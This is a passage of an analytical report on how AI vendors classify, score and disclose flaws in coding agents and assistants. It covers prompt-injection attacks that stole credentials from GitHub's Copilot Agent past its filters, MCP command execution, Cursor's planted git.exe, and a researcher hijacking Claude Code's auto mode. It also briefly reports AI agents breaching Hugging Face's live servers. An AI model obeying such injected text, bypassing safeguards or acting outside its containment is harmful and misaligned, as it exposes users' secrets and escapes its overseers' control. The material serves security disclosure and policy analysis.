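GitHub's Copilot Agent needed a person to assign it the task. But Guan hid the instructions in a part of the problem report that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer who read every visible word would have missed them. GitHub had added a filter to keep credentials away from the agent's commands, a scan for leaked secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past all three and extracted four credentials.

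Anthropic scored its flaw 9.4 out of 10 but paid $100, while Google paid $1,337. Anthropic said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added warnings to the documentation and blocked one command the attack had used. Guan says that a different command would reveal the same information.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then used the product's code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) reported in April that none of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory.

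Anthropic's score measures possible damage, while its reply concerns who should have prevented it, so the high score and small reward are not as contradictory as they seem. The reply has some merit, because GitHub by default withholds credentials from jobs triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project, and a maintainer who overrides that setting has accepted a risk. Still, it is odd to leave a security tool unprepared for hostile text when its job is to read strangers' code.

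The defence is weaker for Copilot, since GitHub had built a filter to prevent the theft and the maintainer had no way to see the instructions. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would ask under its Windows criteria whether the attack defeated the purpose of a security feature. It plainly did, but Microsoft could still decline to issue a fix if it classed the filter as defence in depth. GitHub came close to that classification when it described a known limitation.

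Guan proposes giving each agent only the tools and credentials its job requires. A reviewer that only reads code would lose very little if it couldn't run arbitrary commands. An agent that has to run tests would lose much more, so the vendors' argument about lost functionality is more convincing for Copilot Agent than for Anthropic's reviewer.

### The connector that starts programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard created by Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to tools and data. In a local connection, the assistant's software starts a tool on the same machine by running a command from its settings, and checks only afterward whether the command started a genuine MCP tool. This is convenient when a developer has written the command, but if an application lets outsiders influence those settings, they can run any command they like.

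OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. OX ran commands on six live platforms and got a harmless test version of a malicious tool into nine of 11 MCP directories. It put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

The download counts are the largest of these numbers but the least informative. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that promotes the blogger's own alternative, gives 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on Anthropic's kit, so one installation may count twice, and many installations presumably never give outsiders access to the settings. OX found the 7,000 servers by searching the internet, but the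 200,000 figure is an estimate.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic told OX that the design "does represent a secure default". The Register printed the sentence with a "not", which reverses the meaning. The "not" looks like a mistake, because in OX's own summary, Anthropic also defends the default as secure and leaves developers to check the input.

Other companies took a similar view. LangChain, which makes a framework for building AI applications, said application developers must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's developers said the specification requires starting a program. Google called the behavior a known issue with no fix planned soon. Cursor said the user must click to accept a change to the settings.

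Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local tool "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kit can't defend the assistant's software against it. The local connection "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs tools with reduced permissions has to enforce the separation themselves. A flaw remains in scope if an attacker can reach it through a remote connection or use it to escape a sandbox.

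This reasoning works if a user installs a tool that turns out to be malicious, but it doesn't address OX's main complaint, which is about outsiders choosing the command. In one of OX's cases, the user never chose to install the malicious tool. The code editor Windsurf processed an attacker's text, changed its own settings without showing the user what would change, and ran the attacker's command.

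Cursor's reply about clicking to accept also depends on the software waiting for the click. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) describes an attack in which it didn't wait. A planted Slack message got Cursor's agent to edit the same kind of settings file, and the attacker's command ran even if the user rejected the edit. Cursor fixed the flaw, which received a CVE and a severity score of 8.6.

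OX proposed that Anthropic change MCP to limit applications to commands their developers had set in advance, block risky programs by default, or make developers switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before accepting arbitrary commands. According to SecurityWeek, OX argues that the present design "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". OX's results partly support this. It listed ten products with CVEs that it traced to the design, and only three had a patch when it published.

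A central list of allowed commands, a simple version of OX Security's remedy, could fail unless it also fixed the options for each command. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands, but OX got around the restriction in a single step by using an option of an allowed command to run a forbidden one. A list of complete commands would be safer but would make it harder for users to add new tools. The dangerous mode would be the least burdensome, but developers in a hurry might switch it on.

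According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic later changed its documentation to advise caution with local connections. The warning may help developers who read it, but it doesn't change how the software behaves.

### Cursor runs a stranger's program

Mindgard's dispute with Cursor involved how Cursor looked for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and didn't involve a language model. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project folder itself. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, published on July 14, 2026, reported that a repository could include a malicious program with Git's name, and that Cursor would run it when a developer opened the folder. Cursor showed no warning and ran the program again at intervals.

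Mindgard reported the flaw on December 15, 2025. A month later, Cursor's security chief explained that an automated invitation to the bounty programme had failed. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) reports that Mindgard then resubmitted the report, and the bounty platform HackerOne closed it the next day as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on January 20 that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and heard nothing, so it published everything.

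Cursor replied a day after publication. It took responsibility for not replying to Mindgard promptly but maintained that the report was out of scope, because the attack needed a malicious file already in a folder the customer had chosen to open. It pointed worried customers to Workspace Trust, which "when enabled" opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard hadn't tested that mode, and The Hacker News noted that it would help only if Cursor checked for trust before looking for Git.

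On July 17 the security company VulnCheck assigned the flaw a CVE with a score of 8.8. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) classes it as an untrusted search path, a recognised type of weakness unrelated to AI. In August Cursor added to its statement that the editor no longer looks for Git in the open folder, and told users to update to version 3.13.25 or later.

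It isn't clear when the behaviour changed. A customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, cites press reports in which a spokesperson said Cursor had addressed the issue on July 13, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard last tested the editor on April 30, so it could have missed a change in July. But Cursor's first statement, two days after the supposed fix, didn't mention any change to the software.

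Cursor never withdrew its view that the report was out of scope, but its fix undermines one possible defence of the old behaviour, that users wanted it. Cursor still uses Git, and nothing in its description of the fix suggests that users lost a feature. Running any program a stranger had named after Git was a side effect of how Cursor searched for Git, and customers had never asked for it.

The security firm Cymulate had reported the same type of flaw in several products by June. The vendors judged the reports differently, according to The Hacker News.

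| Product | Vendor's decision | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's editor | Out of scope | By August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Accepted, paid a bounty, then lowered the severity | None by June 4 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Accepted as valid | None by June 4 |
| OpenAI's Codex desktop app | Not applicable | None by June 4 |

OpenAI reasoned that someone who can replace Git on a computer already has access to that computer. This reasoning would fit the administrator-to-kernel precedent if the attacker had replaced the real Git. But in the attack Cymulate reported, the attacker only had to publish a repository and wait for a developer to open it. GitHub's product ran the planted program before showing its trust prompt, so nobody could claim the user had approved the folder.

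Cursor faced a similar complaint about its command-line agent that summer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Manifold Security reported on July 20 that a repository could run commands before the trust prompt appeared, and outside the sandbox even if the developer had enabled it. Three days later Cursor changed the agent to run the commands only after the prompt. It then closed the report as informative, partly because Manifold hadn't demonstrated a way to bypass Workspace Trust. Cursor published no advisory, and Manifold says the sandbox problem remains.

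Cursor's explanation is difficult to accept because a command that runs before the trust prompt doesn't need to bypass it. Cursor had also issued a CVE in 2025 for a file in the same project directory that started an attacker's program when someone opened the folder.

Another product's developers made a different choice and patched a flaw, even though exploiting it required narrower conditions. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a coding tool that could run an attacker's command when a developer viewed changes to a file. The attack relied on a local settings file that people don't receive when they copy a repository from GitLab in the usual way, but the flaw still received a CVE. GitLab found the same type of flaw in several widely used coding agents, and observed that each agent's developers tend to fix only the attack route used in their own last incident. This supports the argument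 for shared fixes, although here no single vendor controls the software that all of them would need to change.

### Evidence that could divide responsibility

Vendors say the user approved the action, while researchers such as Weizman say everyone clicks through approval prompts without reading them. In these disputes, neither side has supported its claim with figures on how often people read the prompts. A vendor could test this by giving developers an ordinary task that involves opening several unfamiliar repositories, some of which contain a harmless stand-in for malware. If developers approve 95% of the repositories with the stand-in and 95% of those without it, the prompt isn't helping them tell the two apart, and it stops only one attack in 20.

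The test should also vary the wording. Suppose developers approve 95% of the dangerous folders when the prompt asks a general question about trust, but 40% when it names the program about to run. The vendor would then be responsible for much of that difference, because only the vendor can rewrite the prompt. If even the clearest wording made no difference, vendors could no longer rely on consent and would need a sandbox or a safer default. High approval rates wouldn't necessarily mean that developers are careless, because if one repository in 1,000 is malicious, someone who always clicks "Trust" is right 99.9% of the time.

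Vendors could also publish how many customers use each protection. Workspace Trust does little to justify Cursor's position if few customers have it switched on. GitHub could count the projects that give credentials to jobs outsiders can trigger. If maintainers rarely override the safe default, those who do bear more responsibility. If a popular template overrides it for them, the template's author shares that responsibility. OX found 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, a tool meant for local use, which suggests a vendor can't assume people will deploy its product as intended.

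The disruption a fix would cause is probably the easiest of these to measure. Before changing a default, a vendor could try the change on a large sample of existing projects and count how many stop working. For MCP, Anthropic could check how many real configurations would fail under each of OX's proposals. If a fixed list of commands broke 2% of them, the case for making the change centrally would be strong, especially if most of that 2% would still work in the dangerous mode. If it broke 60%, Anthropic's refusal would look much more reasonable, and application developers would have to do more of the work.

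## What customers and users are told

Suppose the hiring assistant has emailed some applicants' CVs to a stranger, and its vendor has since fixed the flaw. The employer would want to know when the leak was possible and whether to warn anyone, but what it hears depends largely on how the vendor classified the flaw. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, a public identifier and a severity score. After OX Security's report on MCP, Anthropic changed a page of documentation. Microsoft closed Russell's four Copilot reports and so had no vulnerability to announce, which left customers to hear about them from Russell and the press.

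### Who assigns the identifiers

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that may assign CVEs. Many are vendors that assign them to flaws in their own products, and others are researchers, bounty platforms or national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

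The word "implicit" makes this broader than the vendors' test, at least as written. A CNA could count a protection that the vendor never promised but customers reasonably assume, for example that a CV can't trigger an email.

The vendor usually decides first, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope has a right of first refusal. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines to assign a CVE, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign one. But if the flaw is private and the vendor's CNA finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to begin a formal dispute. This gives rejected researchers an awkward incentive to publish, because publishing makes it easier to get a second opinion.

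A vendor's rejection doesn't have to be final, as VulnCheck's CVE for the Cursor flaw shows. Under CVE rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can at least discuss the issue.

Two of the exclusions matter a lot for AI. Behaviour with no security impact should not count, which rules out ordinary hallucinations and most biased output. The ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most jailbreaks that get past a content filter would probably be excluded on this basis. An injection that gets past a filter and steals someone's email should still qualify, because of the theft.

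The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities by the fixes they need, so flaws that a vendor can fix independently should get separate CVEs, as the three ReLeak routes did. This supports Thacker's complaint about bounty managers who merge every prompt injection into one report.

A related rule affects how many CVEs the MCP problem should receive. Each product that uses another product's function unsafely needs its own CVE, unless there is no safe way to use the function, in which case the function gets a single CVE. Anthropic says developers can make local connections safe by checking the input, which implies many separate records, like the ten that OX listed. OX blames the design, which suggests a single record. Anthropic's position seems to fit the rule better, since a developer can set the commands in advance. But a customer who reads ten separate records may not realise that they have a common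 cause.

### Flaws that customers cannot patch

A CVE identifies which version to replace when people install software themselves, but Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so its customers have nothing to replace. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, earlier CVE criteria excluded flaws in some increasingly common kinds of IT service. Members of the CVE Board explained on the podcast We Speak CVE that the 2024 edition of the rules made assignment technology-neutral. Under the current edition, a CNA can't base its decision solely on whether a product is a cloud service or uses AI. Records that cover only hosted services carry a special tag.

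A vendor can still fix a flaw in a hosted service without telling anyone. The rules recommend, but don't require, that CNAs disclose a vulnerability that could cause significant harm or that requires other people to act or assess their risk. If the vendor doesn't intend to disclose the flaw and nobody else is expected to, it must not assign a CVE. Customers still need to assess their risk after a vendor repairs its servers, though the vendor might argue that they have no action to take. For example, the employer with the leaking hiring assistant has to decide whether to contact applicants.

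Microsoft assigns CVE numbers to at least some Copilot flaws, but as of April 2026 Anthropic, Google and GitHub had issued no CVEs for the credential thefts that Guan demonstrated.

Even a flaw with an official identifier may come with very little information. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, mirrors EchoLeak's official record, which describes the flaw in one sentence: AI command injection in M365 Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The field for affected versions contains only a dash. The record doesn't include how long customers were exposed, which data was at risk or how they could check their own logs.

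GCVE (2025) lists an October 2025 record with the same title as EchoLeak's, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". For another Copilot flaw, published in August 2025, the summary in GCVE (2025) only repeats the title. Microsoft could tell customers more within the existing format, because CNAs may identify affected products by date as well as by version. Start and end dates would be more useful to the employer than a version number.

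Tools that rank vulnerabilities also handle hosted flaws badly. EPSS is an automated estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Field Effect, a security company, reported in 2025 that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and that customers needed to do nothing. But on November 16, 2026, EPSS still gave EchoLeak a 7% chance and ranked it above 94% of other flaws, according to GCVE. A customer who sorted CVEs by EPSS would find EchoLeak near the top, long after Microsoft had fixed it.

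### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Most CVE records also include a score from CVSS, a standard maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. The base score reflects features of the flaw that don't change over time and assumes the reasonable worst case, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*.

The calculation has two parts, the damage and how easily an attacker can cause it. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines them into an impact base:

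ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The next step depends on scope, which is "changed" if the damage reaches past the vulnerable component into something under separate control.

If the scope is unchanged, multiplying ISS by 6.42 gives the Impact. If it is changed, the formula is longer:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Ease of attack is a product of four weights, for the attacker's location (AV), the attack's complexity (AC), the privileges it requires (PR) and whether the victim has to do anything (UI):

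Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope is changed. The result can't exceed 10, and assessors round it up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or negative, the base score is 0.

EchoLeak's record contains two sets of inputs, one from Microsoft and one from NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database.

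| Input | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's location | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity loss | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability loss | None (0) | None (0) |
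| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

Microsoft's inputs give:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 ≈ 4.717
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887
- Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

With NIST's inputs, Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.595. Adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

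Microsoft and NIST agreed that a remote attacker could steal highly sensitive data, but disagreed about scope and integrity. Changing only the scope would raise NIST's score to 8.6, and adding a low integrity loss would bring it to Microsoft's 9.3. Perhaps Microsoft reasoned that a flaw in Copilot exposed files held by other services, while NIST treated Copilot and those services as one system. Both readings are defensible, but a customer may see only one score. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the 9.3.

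Microsoft and NIST also both chose "none" for user interaction, although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. If Microsoft had counted the question as user interaction, the weight for user interaction would have dropped to 0.62 and the score to 8.2. The same change would have lowered NIST's score from 7.5 to 6.5. Those are also the two scores reported for SearchLeak.

### A dangerous answer scores zero

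When a chatbot gives someone false reassurance about combining two medicines, nobody has read private data, changed a system without authority or stopped it from working. The values for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) are therefore all zero, and ISS is 1 − (1 × 1 × 1), or 0. Impact is 0 with unchanged scope and about −0.22 with changed scope, so the base score is 0 in both cases. It stays at 0 even if anyone can get the answer with an ordinary question, and whether the user ignores the advice or follows it and dies.

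If an attacker plants the same advice on a web page and the chatbot repeats it, the patient still takes the same medicines, but an assessor could reasonably count a low loss of integrity. Impact would then be 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.412, and the score would be 5.3, assuming the other inputs match NIST's for EchoLeak.

A chatbot's false medical answer scores zero because the formula was designed to measure the severity of security flaws, not medical harm. Most customers would never see that score, because the CVE rules would normally keep the false answer from getting a record. The danger is that a hospital choosing a chatbot might look up its CVEs, find none, and conclude that the product is safe.

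### Scores designed for AI

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines a CVSS score with a rating of the features that make an agent riskier, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. The added rating is useful because the harm a mistake causes depends partly on these features. In the invoice example, the same mistake by the same model led to an odd summary in one product and a theft in another.

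Rating an agent's features has some drawbacks, though. The rating describes the product more than the flaw, so even trivial bugs in a powerful agent could look serious. Averaging the rating with a CVSS score could also make a serious flaw look less severe. EchoLeak's 9.3 and a rating of 5 for Copilot's features, for example, would average about 7.2. More inputs also give assessors more to disagree about, and Microsoft and NIST ended up 1.8 points apart on EchoLeak with only eight inputs.

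Scoring a system's autonomy, tools and memory doesn't help much with advice about medicines, because a chatbot can give deadly advice without any of them. A score for harmful output would have to include how often the harmful answer appears, how many people see it, how badly it could hurt them and whether the damage is reversible. If a chatbot answers a million medical questions a month and gets one in 1,000 dangerously wrong, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers. But only the vendor knows how many questions the chatbot answers, and nobody knows how many users act on what they read.

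A single scale would also have to rank recommending a dangerous dose against using a racial slur or giving an unfair job score. That ranking is a value judgment that assessors can't settle by examining the product, and a precise-looking score might hide it. Publishing the error rate and the number of people affected would probably be more honest than combining them into one score.

### Two figures for Claude Code

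Customers also increasingly see the share of attacks that succeed against a product. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode an automated check, rather than the user, approves each action.

To support the change, Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the result, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen succeeded against three of its models running in auto mode. Nearly 6% of the attacks did work against a comparable mode in OpenAI's Codex.

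Within weeks, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of his attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tested three variants of one attack five times each, on Opus 5 in auto mode. The commissioned test used a fixed set of scenarios, whereas Rehberger designed his attack for Claude Code and built it from steps that each looked harmless.

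Chance doesn't explain the difference, even though both samples are small. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and a scenario that fails once may nearly always fail again. In that case there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit rises to about 4%. Rehberger's three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate between 15% and 95%, which is well above 4% even at the low end.

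Both figures can be correct. The 0% describes the attacks that Trajectory Labs chose, and Rehberger called his results representative of "a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Customers can't learn from either figure how often strangers will hijack Claude Code in ordinary use.

Rehberger says Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase of the reply, auto mode exists for convenience, and the classifier that checks each action may miss some attacks, so the mode is "not a security guarantee". The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic.

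The CVE rules could support either side. Anthropic could point to the exclusion for getting past imperfect detection. Rehberger could reply that CNAs should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, and auto mode is now the default. Making it the default strengthened the case for a CVE, even if the code stayed the same, because the rules generally exclude well-documented changes that users make to their own settings, and turning on auto mode used to be such a change.

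The audience for such figures is also growing. Anthropic said in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Many users of those apps aren't programmers and are unlikely to ask which attacks a test included.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's documentation reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, while a broader Gray Swan test found a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would be roughly 0.13%, and a vendor could truthfully quote 0%, 0.13% or 2.0% for the same model.

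Customers can't easily compare vendors because vendors report security results differently. For an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by type of product. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without that breakdown, and Google described Gemini 3's improvement over previous models without giving absolute rates. Publishing more may put a vendor at a disadvantage, because a carefully measured attack success rate of 2% can look worse than a competitor's claim that its model is more secure than ever.

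### What users notice and what they believe

Anthropic's announcement also included an experiment on how well people review an agent's actions. As Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

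By these figures, people let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, while auto mode lets through 11. Users would be worse off with auto mode only if their agents encountered nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. That could happen if people leave agents running much longer, but for most users the change looks like an improvement. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, though he wants more independent evidence on prompt injection.

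Anthropic's own figure from the experiment also gives some support to Weizman's argument, in the dispute over Workspace Trust, that the click protects nobody. The situations aren't identical, since the testers were approving one command among many and may have cared less about a test project than about their own files. Even so, a vendor that cites 13.6% as a reason to replace human approval can't easily treat human approval as a strong boundary elsewhere.

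None of this shows what people believe an assistant can do with their data, or whether learning of a flaw changes their trust in it. A tester may fully understand the risk of a dangerous command and still approve it out of boredom. There is little evidence on either question, so there is little basis for vendors to claim that disclosing flaws would scare customers away or for researchers to claim that it would make customers more careful.

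### How much to tell them

Vendors have two sensible reasons to tell customers and users less. A notice can alarm people about a problem that no longer exists, and it can give attackers useful information.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, shows how a notice can alarm customers. They saw a critical score of 9.3 for a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation in its June 2025 entry. Someone who read only the score might have switched off Copilot for no good reason. The remedy is a fuller notice that includes details such as the date of the fix and whether the vendor found any victims. If vendors said nothing, customers couldn't judge the risk for themselves, and they might be more alarmed if they later learned of the flaw from a newspaper.

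The worry that published details will help attackers is strongest for software that customers install, because many of them update late and can be attacked in the meantime. A vendor can fix a hosted service for everyone at once. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* lists four public exploits or demonstrations of EchoLeak, and none of them should still work on Copilot if Microsoft's fix is complete. They could inspire similar attacks, as the repeated use of Bing in the Copilot attacks suggests. Still, vendors have less reason for secrecy about a hosted flaw once they have fixed it, but the records for such flaws can be among the least informative.

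Rehberger's attack is harder to judge because Anthropic has not announced a fix. A full public account helps attackers copy the attack, but it also gives customers practical advice. Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, though Anthropic could give the same advice without describing any attack. A warning that auto mode is not a security guarantee would be most useful next to the 0% figure, where customers decide how much to rely on auto mode.

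## What laws and public bodies count as a vulnerability or an incident

Vendors largely choose what to tell their customers, but new laws require some of them to report certain flaws and incidents to governments. Under most of these laws, the duty to report depends on whether someone was harmed or a criminal exploited a flaw, and hardly at all on which protections the vendor promised. A vendor may therefore pay a large bounty for a flaw it never has to report, and may have to report a discriminatory hiring score that its bounty program excludes.

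### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists them:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
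- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these outcomes requires an attacker. The European Commission's draft guidance on the definition, published in September 2025, includes the example of an incorrect medical analysis that harms a patient because a doctor relies on it, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). Dangerous medical advice that scores zero under CVSS could therefore be a serious incident, while EchoLeak, which scored 9.3, is not known to have led to any of the four outcomes.

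The hiring assistant would normally be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. If it gave applicants lower scores because of their ethnicity, it could infringe EU discrimination law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act's definition of an incident is much closer to the harm-based view than any vendor's bounty rules are. But it isn't clear how many unfair scores would count as an incident, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

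The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Having to inform the authorities first may be awkward for vendors that are used to repairing hosted services within hours.

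These duties may not bind anyone yet. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July postponed the obligations for those systems. For recruitment software, the new date is December 2, 2027. A regulator could argue that the reporting duty already applies, but it would be strange to demand reports about systems that don't yet have to meet the Act's standards.

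The postponed standards include Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The word "outputs" makes this broader than most vendors' rules. A candidate who hides text in a CV to raise their own score has altered an output, even if no data leaves the system. Article 15 names data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection, though its wording seems to cover indirect prompt injection. The wording is a poorer fit for the recruiter who extracts the salary bands, because the recruiter is an authorised user. The defences need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

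### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, providers of these models must track serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. The draft guidance on high-risk systems (European Commission, 2025) does not cover these duties.

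The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the reporting deadlines that the AI Act leaves out. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused. Signatories have two days to make an initial report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, such as a cyberattack or the theft of its weights. Cybersecurity breaches are not among the Act's four outcomes, so the code's definition of a serious incident is a little closer to the one security teams use.

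The agent breaches of 2026 were the Commission's first test of these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission before they disclosed the breaches publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

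Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act requires companies to report these cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the requirement may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even this breach.

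The reporting duty depends largely on an exclusion for research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an internal research model, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the AI Office could reply that agents running code on another company's live servers were operating in those conditions. OpenAI would presumably answer that it never intended a real-world test. If that argument succeeds, a developer whose containment fails would have a lighter reporting duty than one that deliberately tests in public, which seems a poor result for a safety law.

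### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, including the remote processing they need to work. An installed coding agent such as Cursor's editor is clearly such a product, but a chatbot that people use only through a website may not be.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broader than the vendors' test because it doesn't depend on what the vendor promised to protect. It also combines weaknesses and vulnerabilities, which David C and many other security engineers keep separate. On a plain reading, an agent's tendency to obey text from strangers is a vulnerability, as Miessler would want.

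From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. If regulators counted general susceptibility to prompt injection as an exploitable vulnerability, probably no current agent could comply. Like vendors, they will more likely look at particular routes, such as a web request that carries private data out. The requirement also depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the risks, so it may allow some flaws that nobody can remove completely.

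The reporting duty is much narrower than the definition of a vulnerability. It covers only severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if reliable evidence shows a malicious actor using it against a system whose owner hasn't agreed to this. A researcher's attack on their own account doesn't meet that condition, however much data it could have taken.

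The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer files once, through a shared platform, with a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally sees the report at the same time.

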